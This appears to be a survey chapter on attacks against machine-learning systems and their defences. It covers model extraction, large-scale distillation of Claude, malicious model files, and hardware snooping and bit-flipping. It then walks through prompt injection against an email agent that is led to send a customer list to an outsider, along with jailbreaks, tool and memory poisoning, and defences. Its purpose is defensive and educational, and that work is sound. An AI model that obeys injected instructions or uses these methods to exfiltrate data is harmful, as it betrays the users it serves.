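ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

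where *p* is the probability of spam. The attacker sends three messages:

| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Answer *p* | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5 |

So the bias *b* is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker can check the copy on a fourth message, (1, 1), for which it predicts log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.818. Copying a model with *d* features this way takes *d* + 1 queries, not counting the check.

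Rounding the answers gives only limited protection. With one decimal place, the service would return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the attacker would get a bias of about 0.41 and weights of about 1.79 and −0.81. This copy gives the same verdicts as the original filter on all four possible messages. If the service returns only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker can't distinguish these weights and bias from ones twice as large, because both produce the same labels. He doesn't need to if he only wants to reproduce the filter's verdicts.

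Neural networks are much harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Jagielski and others which found that exact extraction is impossible, partly because swapping two units inside a network rearranges its parameters without changing its outputs. The same work found that even finding a network that behaves identically is computationally prohibitive in general. Attackers sometimes get around these limits by taking measurements from the hardware, but more often they settle for a copy that is good enough for their purposes.

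### Copying at industrial scale

An attacker makes such a copy by training a model on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did with their substitute digit classifiers. Developers of language models call this technique distillation. They routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but its use on a competitor's model is disputed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training material. Others asked it to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards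 in training another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek in a February letter to a US House committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

In September Anthropic reported a larger number, attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Two days earlier the FBI and two other US agencies had named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

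Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for the export controls it supports. It says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. That is reasonable evidence of who sent the queries. Anthropic's claim that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models is harder to check, because counts of exchanges don't show how much of a rival model's ability came from them.

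### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect training, is the one defence here with a mathematical guarantee. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

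ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure. (Neither has anything to do with the size of a change to an input.) In the strictest version δ is zero.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result is more than *e*, or about 2.72, times as likely with a record as without it. A membership test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can then identify at most 0.27% of members. If the merchant thought there was a 50% chance that the rival had trained on the price offer, no answer from the filter could justify raising that estimate above 73%. If his initial estimate were 1%, it could rise to 2.7% at most.

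Differential privacy's guarantee weakens for groups of records. If the supplier sent ten messages and ε is 1 for each, the factor for all ten together is exp(10), or about 22,000. Differential privacy also doesn't protect the model from copying, and Vassilev and colleagues report that it has failed to stop property inference.

The spam filter's scores depend on how many messages contain each word, so adding noise to those counts makes it less accurate. Suppose the owner counts at most 100 different words per message, so that one message can change at most 100 counts by one each. To get ε = 1 for the whole set of counts, he can add random noise with an average size of 100 to every count. In a training set of a million messages, a word that appears in 5% of them has a count of 50,000, and the noise hardly matters. In a set of 1,000 messages, the same word has a count of 50, which is half the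 average size of the noise. Rare words are affected most in either case. This fits a result by Feldman, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, that a learner has to memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy.

DP-SGD is the usual method for training neural networks with differential privacy. At each training step, it caps each example's influence on the update and then adds noise to the total. Abadi and others introduced it in 2016. In their tests on handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.3% without privacy to 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. Classifying digits is easy, so accuracy is likely to fall further on harder tasks.

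Organisations often choose a much larger ε to keep their results useful. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a factor of over 300 million. A guarantee that loose rules out very little, although the real leakage may be far smaller than the limit. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend auditing as well. An auditor can plant distinctive fake records, called canaries, in the training data and check how strongly they show up in the model's outputs. Such an audit can prove that a model leaks, but finding no leak may only mean that the auditor's attack was weak.

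### Query limits, monitoring and watermarks

A service can limit how many queries each customer sends. This does not prevent the merchant's membership test, because he queries the real filter only once and does the rest on his own computers. It also fails against anyone with enough accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 per account, and a cap low enough to stop that would also restrict many paying customers.

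Providers monitor for patterns across accounts. Anthropic linked the Alibaba accounts because they all used one fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning. But resellers mix copying queries with ordinary customers' requests, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' live questions to Claude and training on the answers. These questions look like normal use because real people ask them.

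In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the measures include charges for blocked queries and a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This is the best result any company has reported against large-scale copying, but a 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three February campaigns combined. The measures mainly protect the reasoning, so a copier can still train on the final answers.

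Watermarking is meant to let a model's owner prove afterwards that it was copied. In one method, the owner trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. This can identify a stolen model file, but a copy trained on the model's answers to ordinary queries may not have learned the odd answers, because the secret inputs may not have been among those queries.

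The owner can instead mark the answers. A secret key divides the vocabulary in half, and the model slightly favours words from one half. An unmarked 200-word answer would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations higher, and about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would reach it by chance. If the copier has another model paraphrase the 130-count answer, and this replaces half the words at random, the expected count drops to 115, which about one in 50 unmarked texts would reach. Wang and Luan list paraphrasing among the standard ways to remove text watermarks, and they cite a proof that one family of watermarks becomes less robust the more an attacker edits the text. The owner can compensate by collecting more text from the suspected copy, provided that enough of the mark survived the copy's training.

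## What can go wrong in the software, files and hardware around the model?

An attacker who gets into the computer that runs a model may not need altered pictures or thousands of queries. The seven studies that Chen and Babar class as system-oriented cover malicious training code, flaws in libraries, hidden communication between participants in federated learning, and attacks on hardware. Chen and Babar do not mention the pickle file format when discussing these attacks, although it gives attackers one of the easiest ways in.

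### Files that run code when they open

Suppose the owner of the spam filter downloads a pretrained model from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. Many models come as pickle files, and pickle is Python's general tool for saving almost any Python object. Opening a pickle file is therefore riskier than opening a file that contains only numbers, which would be fairly safe.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild a saved object. Most of the instructions create ordinary values such as numbers and lists, but the file can also name any function on the computer and make Python call it. Legitimate libraries need this, for example to rebuild a table of weights with their own loading function. An attacker can instead name the function that passes commands to the operating system. The command runs while the file is loading, before the filter has processed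 any messages. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PickleBall* that people have published warnings about this since 2011. Attackers have used malicious pickle files on Hugging Face to steal login details and gain remote control of victims' computers.

In 2022, Hugging Face released SafeTensors, a safer format that stores only the weights and so contains no instructions to abuse. The owner still needs code that defines the network's layers, and getting that code from a stranger brings back the same risk. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has a restricted loader that reads pickle files but allows only a short list of functions. The ONNX format describes a model as a series of operations from a fixed list, which suits inference better than training.

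Adoption of safer formats has been slow. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files. Kellas and colleagues also found that, of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle files, 15.4% held at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader could not load. The text-processing library Flair turns the restricted loader off to load its own models. Hugging Face has a tool that offers to convert repositories to SafeTensors, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 83.5% of the tool's proposed changes remained unmerged.

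*PickleBall* presents a tool for making the old pickle format safer. The tool analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions a harmless model from that library needs, and blocks the rest. In a test, it loaded 79.8% of the harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. An attacker could still try to do damage using only the permitted functions.

### Why avoiding pickle is not enough

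*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines two tools advertised as loading models safely without pickle: Keras, a framework for neural networks, and Skops, which saves models from the scikit-learn library. Both describe the model in JSON, a text format that cannot run code itself, but the software looks up the parts named in the JSON and runs the code it finds.

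In one attack, the researchers put the name of Python's standard function for starting other programs where Keras expected the name of a layer. Keras checked only that the name belonged to a function, and then called it, even with "safe mode" on. The maintainers then accepted names only from a list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers bypassed this restriction by naming an internal Keras function that turns safe mode off. They also found that safe mode had no effect on files in an older Keras format, and that Keras gave no warning of this.

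Three more flaws in Skops brought the total to six, and each let an attacker run any code. The maintainers fixed them all, but the fixes protect only people who install them. Even after Keras released the version that fixed the first flaw, its versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones.

### How many public models are malicious?

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results to users. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. Hugging Face labelled two working attacks on Skops "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. One scanner recognised a malicious pickle file under its usual extension but not when the researchers changed the extension to ".skops". Scanners also marked harmless Keras models "Unsafe" merely because they contained a Lambda layer, which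 can hold custom Python code.

Such false alarms make it hard to count malicious models. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, about one for every 27 repositories. In June 2026, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues reported far fewer in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. They loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and recorded the requests each one made to the operating system. They had used about 1,600 other models to list the normal requests for each framework and stage, and they treated any other request as suspicious. For example, a model that loads from a local disk has no obvious reason to contact a distant server. Their tool flagged 23 files, about one in 3,400, and manual checks confirmed that all 23 were malicious.

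The difference comes mostly from definitions, since a suspicious feature is much more common than an attack. But 23 is a minimum, because the researchers did not check the unflagged files for attacks their tool had missed, and they excluded about 10,800 files that needed extra software to run.

A malicious model can also attack during inference, when somebody uses it. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, lets a model include operations that read files or send data over a network as part of its calculations. In one test attack, a model used inference to send a private login key to the attacker. The tool caught all 31 test attacks, which acted at loading or at inference. The study lists training as a third stage when a model could attack its user, but did not test it. The large survey of public files covered only loading, so it doesn't estimate how many attack later.

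The 2026 study also compared its tool with others on 334 pickle-based models from the *PickleBall* dataset. The results depend heavily on what counts as malicious. Under the study's own labels, 59 of the files were malicious and 275 harmless, compared with 80 malicious and 254 harmless under the earlier labels.

| Tool | False alarms, new labels | Missed attacks, new labels | False alarms, earlier labels | Missed attacks, earlier labels |
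|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's ModelScan | 35 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| *PickleBall* | 73 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| The 2026 tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

The 21 files the researchers relabelled as harmless are exactly the ones their tool missed. Eighteen of them only print a message or do something similar, so the change is defensible, but the tool's perfect score depends on it. A company might reasonably want to know that a downloaded model contains somebody's test of whether code will run. The restricted loader's "false alarms" are harmless files that it refuses to open, and PyTorch never designed it to open complete models.

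More generally, a malicious file can escape detection by behaving harmlessly while a tool watches it run. Ordinary malware has long done this, and the 2026 tool has no defence against it.

The filter's owner has two other controls. The first is to accept only signed files. A publisher's digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a malicious publisher can sign a malicious file. The second is to open the model on an isolated machine with no network connection, passwords or private mail. This limits the damage a file can do when it loads, but the filter must eventually read real mail, so the other restrictions have to stay in place while it is in service. Neither control removes a backdoor in the weights, which needs no extra code.

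### Ordinary bugs in libraries

A model also depends on libraries that read images, store data and do arithmetic. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) looked for known vulnerabilities in 845 popular machine-learning projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and nine from a database of security advisories for Python packages. On GitHub, they searched discussions of bugs for security-related words and extracted CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known flaws. Only 11 of the GitHub projects produced usable data, so the 226 vulnerabilities they found come from 20 projects.

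Among the GitHub projects, TensorFlow, OpenCV (an image-processing library), Ray (a distributed-computing framework) and Microsoft's NNI toolkit had the most vulnerabilities. In the advisory database, Notebook, NumPy, PySpark and NLTK had the most. Two kinds of flaw were prominent in both groups: buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker crash or stall a program. Notebook, which runs in a web browser, also had typical web flaws such as cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser.

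Many flaws came from dependencies, the outside components that a library includes. Tidjon and Khomh list 66 of these vulnerabilities. Half came from two TensorFlow components that have nothing to do with learning, the file-transfer tool curl (17) and the small database SQLite (16). Vulnerabilities in Pickle had an average rating of "critical" and affected four projects, while those in the logging library Log4j affected Ray and MLflow.

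These counts are weak evidence of which library is safest. Tidjon and Khomh acknowledge that TensorFlow may have the most recorded flaws because its developers look for them and publish what they find. More than 800 projects contributed nothing to the count, but they may still have had flaws.

A library bug can also change a model's answers. In a case Chen and Babar describe, a memory bug in third-party code used by CNTK, a Microsoft toolkit, led to a misclassification chosen by the attacker. Adversarial training would not have helped, because the fault was outside the model.

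The usual control is an inventory of every component and its version, so a team can quickly check whether a newly announced flaw affects it. The inventory must include components inside other libraries, and it cannot reveal flaws that nobody has announced. The team also needs a patch to install. In a discussion that Tidjon and Khomh reproduce, a commenter says that fixing one flaw in TensorFlow versions 1.15 and 2.0 had become "extremely expensive" and that those versions would no longer get the patch. A company whose model works only with an old version must then rebuild the model or accept the flaw.

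### Training code that smuggles out data

The filter's owner may also run someone else's training code on an isolated machine so that the code cannot send his mail anywhere. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes how such code can instead hide the mail in the trained filter.

If the code's author will later be able to see the model's parameters, the simplest method is to hide private data in their lowest bits. A computer typically stores each parameter in 32 bits, and the lowest ones hardly affect the model's answers. The code trains the model normally, then overwrites those bits with compressed data. A model with a million parameters can carry 2 megabytes if 16 bits of each are used, enough for about a thousand 2-kilobyte emails. Another method adds a term to the training loss that pushes the signs of the parameters to encode the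 data, with plus for 1 and minus for 0. In one experiment, a text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy.

If the attacker can only send queries, the code instead adds made-up inputs to the training set and chooses their labels to encode the private data. The model memorises these examples along with the real ones. Later the attacker generates the same inputs, submits them and reads the data from the answers. With two classes, each answer gives one bit, so a greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, would take 20,000 queries. Song and colleagues reconstructed 17 complete face images this way from a model that only classified faces by gender.

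The attacker here decides what the model will memorise, unlike in attacks on honestly trained models. Isolating the training machine does not help, because the stolen data leave inside the model that the owner wants to use. The owner can overwrite the lowest bits of the parameters with random ones, a countermeasure that Chen and Babar attribute to Song and colleagues, but this does not remove data hidden in the parameters' signs or in memorised labels. The attack is also hard to spot in the code, because the extra loss term looks like an ordinary way to prevent overfitting, and many legitimate programs add artificial examples to a training set. It is safer to use training code that many independent people have examined, and to keep its supplier away from the finished model.

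### Listening to the hardware

Large models usually run on a graphics card, and the main processor sends it the parameters and instructions through a connection called PCIe. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) copied whole neural networks by recording this unencrypted traffic.

The attacker they had in mind is a customer who pays a yearly fee for a machine with a private model inside. The model's owner may have encrypted the disk and protected the software, but the customer can open the case and install a PCIe analyser, a device that engineers use to record the traffic. The attack then has two phases:

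1. The attacker runs models he already knows on the same kind of graphics card, and learns which pieces of traffic correspond to which types of layer.
2. He has the secret model classify one image, records millions of packets, puts them in order and discards the 98 to 99% that are irrelevant. From the rest he reads off the layers, settings and parameters.

Zhu and colleagues tested three networks on three Nvidia cards. Reconstructing a network took 5 to 17 minutes, and each copy was exactly as accurate as the original on 10,000 test images. Physical access therefore lets an attacker make an exact copy, which is rarely possible with queries alone.

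The most direct remedy is to encrypt the traffic, which some newer data-centre cards can do. Both the processor and the card must support encryption, so older machines remain exposed. Chen and Babar also list obfuscation, adding noise and moving some of the work to the main processor, which make the recorded traffic harder, but not impossible, to interpret. Hardware encryption does not stop a customer from copying the model through its answers, or a malicious model file from running on the protected machine.

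### Flipping bits in memory

Attackers can also use hardware to corrupt a model. In a fault attack, they cause errors in a computer's memory or calculations. Some methods, such as disturbing the power supply, usually require physical access to the machine, but Rowhammer only requires running code on the same computer, for instance as another customer of a cloud provider. The attacker's program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change value.

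Flipping a single bit of one weight can change a model's decision. The linear picture filter, for example, has weights of +0.05 and −0.05. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns +0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Unless the pixel with that weight is black, its contribution overwhelms all the others, and the filter blocks the picture. Flipping the weight's lowest bit would have no noticeable effect, so an attacker has to flip the right bit. Storing the weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits how far one flip can move them.

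Memory with error correction repairs single flipped bits, though it may not repair several at once. A cloud customer can rent a whole machine to avoid sharing it with strangers, at a higher price. To detect flipped bits, the owner would have to keep checking the parameters in memory while the model runs, because the file is still intact when its signature is checked at loading. The same check would catch an attack by Costales and others, in which malicious software changes a few parameters of a running model to plant a backdoor. Chen and Babar class that study as model-oriented, although the attack depends on access to the computer's memory.

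### Old problems, and who should fix them

Most of these threats are old software problems. Programmers knew about unsafe file loading and buffer overflows long before Hugging Face existed, and a flaw in curl needs the same patch in TensorFlow as anywhere else. Machine learning has changed people's habits, though. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "models are code", but many companies think of them as data and so download strangers' models, even though few would run a stranger's program on a computer full of customer data.

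That view can become a reason to leave users to protect themselves. When the researchers reported that safe mode had no effect on older Keras files, Google's security team did not consider this something to fix and said that nobody should rely on safe mode for that level of protection. The Keras maintainers disagreed and fixed the problem.

Keras's safe mode seems to make people much less worried about the code a model might run. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners two pieces of Keras code that differed only in whether safe mode was on. With it off, 83% worried that the model might run arbitrary code, compared with 15% with it on. Half of the eight people who still worried were security specialists. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but the effect is large.

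Framework developers are the best people to fix unsafe loading, because one change protects everyone who updates and few users could find such a flaw themselves. Skops asked users to approve unfamiliar components, but flaws in it let a file display one name to users and run something else. Model libraries such as Hugging Face should at least stop labelling a file "Safe" when no scanner could read it. Companies can make the security staff who handle patches, isolation and hardware for other software responsible for them here too.

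Responsibility for malicious training code is harder to assign. Security staff would see an isolated machine that sent nothing out, and the machine-learning team would see an accurate model. Only someone who understands the training process is likely to ask what else the parameters might contain, so the team that chooses the code should be responsible for it.

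## How have language models and agents changed the list of threats?

A spam filter only sorts mail, so an attacker who fools it can do little more than change where a message lands. Suppose the filter's owner replaces it with an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads his mail, looks up customers and sends replies, and he controls it with instructions in ordinary English. Researchers call such a system an agent.

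### Orders and data in one channel

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request enter the model's context, which is the text it works from. The system may add documents from a database. The model then outputs the name of a tool, such as "send email", and the values to use with it. Ordinary software runs the tool, the result goes into the context, and the loop starts again.

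A language model processes everything in its context as one sequence of text. Markers can show which part came from the developer and which from a web page, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat those parts differently. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, but language models offer no way to do this.

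Suppose the merchant wants his rival's customer list. He sends the rival an ordinary enquiry that contains one extra sentence, written for the assistant, which asks for the list. The attack then unfolds as follows:

1. The rival asks his assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
2. The assistant calls its mail-reading tool, and the enquiry enters the context with all the other messages.
3. The model treats the extra sentence as part of its task and looks up the customer list.
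4. It calls the email tool with the merchant's address and the list.
5. The rival receives his summary, which need not mention any of this.

An attacker may need only a victim's email address to steal data. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe a vulnerability called EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company email could send sensitive data to an attacker's server without the user doing anything.

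Private data can also leak without an email tool. Some assistants automatically fetch any web address that appears in their output, so a model can leak data by writing it into an address on the attacker's server. Vassilev and colleagues list other attacks that researchers have demonstrated or described. These can make a model give false summaries or stop using its search tools, or make an email assistant forward the attacker's message to everyone in the user's address book, so that it spreads like a computer worm.

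### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The merchant's attack is an indirect injection, because he put the text in something the model would read. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text himself. The difference matters for defence, because a company can identify and ban a hostile user, but the user in an indirect attack is often the victim.

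Jailbreaking makes a model break its own rules. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why this works. Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model can process but that its safety training did not cover.

The merchant's sentence need not be a jailbreak, because sending files by email is a normal task for the assistant. The instruction is a problem only because it came from the merchant. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little against this kind of injection. An attacker can also combine injection with jailbreaking by hiding a jailbreak in a web page.

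Direct attacks can reveal information too. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Companies may regard these prompts as trade secrets, and leaking a prompt that contains a password would be more serious.

Sources disagree on what counts as prompt injection. Wang and colleagues excluded papers on jailbreaking agents from their survey of prompt injection, while Vassilev and colleagues group jailbreaks with direct injections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines the term much more broadly, as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even if a legitimate user wrote it. Counts of prompt injection from these sources will therefore differ.

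### Generative systems in the NIST taxonomy

The 2025 NIST edition gives indirect prompt injection its own number, NISTAML.015, and lists it in the index under availability, integrity and privacy, but not under misuse. This makes sense because the attacker is not a user trying to get around the owner's limits.

Vassilev and colleagues add resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read while it is running. Older threat models covered attackers who could alter the training data, query the model or change its parameters. A merchant who can only edit a web page that his rival's assistant reads can do none of these things, so by those criteria he would have seemed harmless.

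Vassilev and colleagues give agents only two paragraphs. They warn that attackers could hijack an agent to run code or steal data, and say that security research on agents is in its early stages. Their index has no entry for tool permissions, an agent's memory or messages between agents. This coverage fairly reflected the research in early 2025, but a company deploying agents now would need more detail.

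### What the agent surveys add

Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers and other documents from 2023 to October 2025. They describe an agent by seven design choices: how far it can trust its inputs, what sensitive data it can reach, who decides its sequence of steps, what actions it can take, what it remembers, which tools it can use and how users interact with it. Each choice ranges from rigid to flexible, and more flexibility generally means more risk.

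Untrusted inputs, lasting memory and outside tools give attackers more ways in. Letting the model plan its own steps makes it easier to divert. How much damage an attack can do depends on the model's access to sensitive data and powerful actions. The owner of the mail assistant cannot stop strangers from writing to him, but he could allow the assistant only to draft replies, not send them, which would block the last step of the merchant's plan.

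Tools create a risk with no close parallel in the spam filter. An agent chooses a tool partly by reading its name and description, so whoever writes the description can put instructions there. Many agents connect to tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a practical demonstration of poisoned tool descriptions by the company Invariant Labs. It also cites work by the security group Unit 42, which found that a server offering tools through MCP could pass hidden instructions to the model.

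Some attacks on agents contain no instructions. Language models sometimes invent names of software packages, and Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register malicious packages under the names that models invent most often. A coding agent that invents one of these names then installs the attacker's package, and a filter that searches for suspicious instructions would not detect it.

Memory lets an attack outlast the message that carried it. If an assistant saves notes about each correspondent, a false note from one email could affect its replies months later. In systems with several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an injected instruction can spread from an agent that reads web pages to one that can make payments.

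In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) published a list of ten leading risks for agents, with input from more than 100 contributors. Its categories overlap with those in the surveys, but the same threats fall under different categories in different sources.

| | Vassilev and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | OWASP agent list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
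| Memory | Poisoned knowledge bases, under indirect injection | Attack by someone with access to the agent's internals | Indirect injection hidden in memory or logs | Own entry |
| Tools and connectors | Third-party plug-ins, under supply chain | Attack by an outsider who supplies or alters a tool | Tool results count as untrusted input | Entries for tool misuse and supply chain |
| Links between agents | No category | Part of the system's design, with some defences | Two of 37 attack papers | Own entry |

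The disagreement about memory affects which defences an owner might choose. Kim and colleagues assign memory poisoning to an internal attacker, whom they consider less realistic than an outsider. This seems too narrow, because an outsider can get text into the memory of any assistant that takes notes on what it reads. An owner who relied on their classification might protect the memory files from intruders but still let anyone who messages the assistant add to them.

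The surveys also disagree about whether existing defences protect against attacks that waste an agent's time or money. Wang and colleagues found that none of the defences in the 41 papers they reviewed protected availability. Kim and colleagues say that monitoring, human approval and access control give some protection against such attacks. They probably differ because Wang and colleagues looked only for defences against prompt injection, while spending limits and permissions are general security measures.

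Kim and colleagues call their survey the first comprehensive one on agent security. Eight months later, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) still found no focused list of malicious attacks on agents and matching defences. It classifies attacks by their mechanism or by the part they enter through, and reports gaps in the evidence for defences. A broad survey does not necessarily cover agents well, either. Wang and Luan's survey, from the same month as Kim and colleagues', includes jailbreaks among its main attack classes but not prompt injection.

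### The OWASP lists

OWASP, a non-profit foundation, keeps a separate list of security risks for applications built on language models and published the third edition in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists them in order as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoning of data and models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the databases used for retrieval, and improper handling of outputs.

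CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* reports that this edition of the OWASP list is the first to use evidence from incidents. A community vote counted for 75% of the ranking and a set of 7,714 incidents for 25%. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, so its first place depended on the vote.

According to OWASP, few successful injections reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rarer than practitioners think. Classification could also lower the count, because a database might record the merchant's theft of the customer list as a disclosure of sensitive information, the second-ranked risk, instead of an injection.

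The evidence is less divided for excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. This risk rose from sixth place to third. In a statement published by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity sponsors the project and sells security for agents, but the recommended remedy, removing tools and permissions that an agent doesn't need, costs little.

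The agent list covers what can go wrong once a model takes actions. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes hijacked goals, unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. CyberSaint also mentions tool misuse, abuse of privileges and rogue agents. The two lists overlap and are meant to be used together. For example, the merchant's email would count as prompt injection and excessive agency on the language-model list and as a hijacked goal on the agent list.

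### How often do injections work in tests?

Reported success rates for prompt injection vary widely. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* cites rates of up to 47% from InjecAgent, a benchmark that tested 30 agents, and up to 84.3% from the Agent Security Bench benchmark. Both figures are the worst results from tests that predate the agents of 2026. They are good evidence that injection can often work against a badly protected agent, but they don't measure how often it works against current agents.

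*INFUSE* (October 2026) is a benchmark of 40 long tasks that agents carry out in real, isolated computing environments. It plants injected text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output or archives, and records which of these an agent was reading when the attack took effect. Developers can use these results to decide which input to restrict first. An overall attack success rate would not distinguish an agent that follows any instruction it finds in a configuration file from one that is slightly vulnerable everywhere.

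The choice of attack also affects how much a test shows about a defence. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to find effective text, but defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written examples. Researchers made the same mistake when they tested image defences with weak attacks. So if few of a fixed set of old injections succeed, that is only weak evidence that a system is safe.

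An agent that reads mail from anyone may be vulnerable even if prompt injections rarely succeed. If each injection has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one success.

### Training and filtering the model

Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 18 deal with the text going into or out of the model. Some use a second model to detect injected instructions. Others wrap outside text in special markers and tell the main model to treat it only as data. Another seven either train the model to follow instructions only from the proper part of its context or monitor its internal activity. For instance, a detector can flag a sharp shift in the model's attention from the system prompt to a passage in an email.

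These defences are attractive because they leave the rest of the agent unchanged. A small detector runs quickly, while a large one usually detects more but requires another model call. But Kim and colleagues report that adaptive attacks often get past detectors that use models. The boundary between data and instructions is also unclear. "Please send the invoice to our new address" is an instruction in an untrusted email, but it may also be a message the assistant should handle.

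False alarms make the agent less useful. If the owner receives 500 messages a day and the detector wrongly blocks 1% of them, he loses five legitimate messages a day. Many defences also reject a whole message, or abandon the whole task, when only one sentence is suspicious. Only six of the 41 papers describe a defence that can isolate the suspicious passage or a smaller part of it.

### Limiting what the system may do

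The other 16 papers restrict the agent's actions, so that an injection does limited harm even if the model obeys it. One method, information-flow control, attaches a label to each piece of data and tracks it. In the simplest version, the owner's requests have trust 1, incoming mail has trust 0, and anything the model produces gets the lowest trust of its inputs:

trust(output) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ))

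Once the merchant's email is in the context, any action the model proposes has trust 0. If sending mail to an outside address requires trust 1, the software blocks the theft of the customer list, however cleverly the merchant worded his request. It also blocks a legitimate reply to a customer, because the reply depends on the customer's message.

Researchers have tried to make the labels less crude. One approach runs the model with and without the untrusted message and checks whether the proposed action changes, which requires at least one extra run. Another keeps the message out of the main model's context and gives the model only a name that the software can track, such as "message 3".

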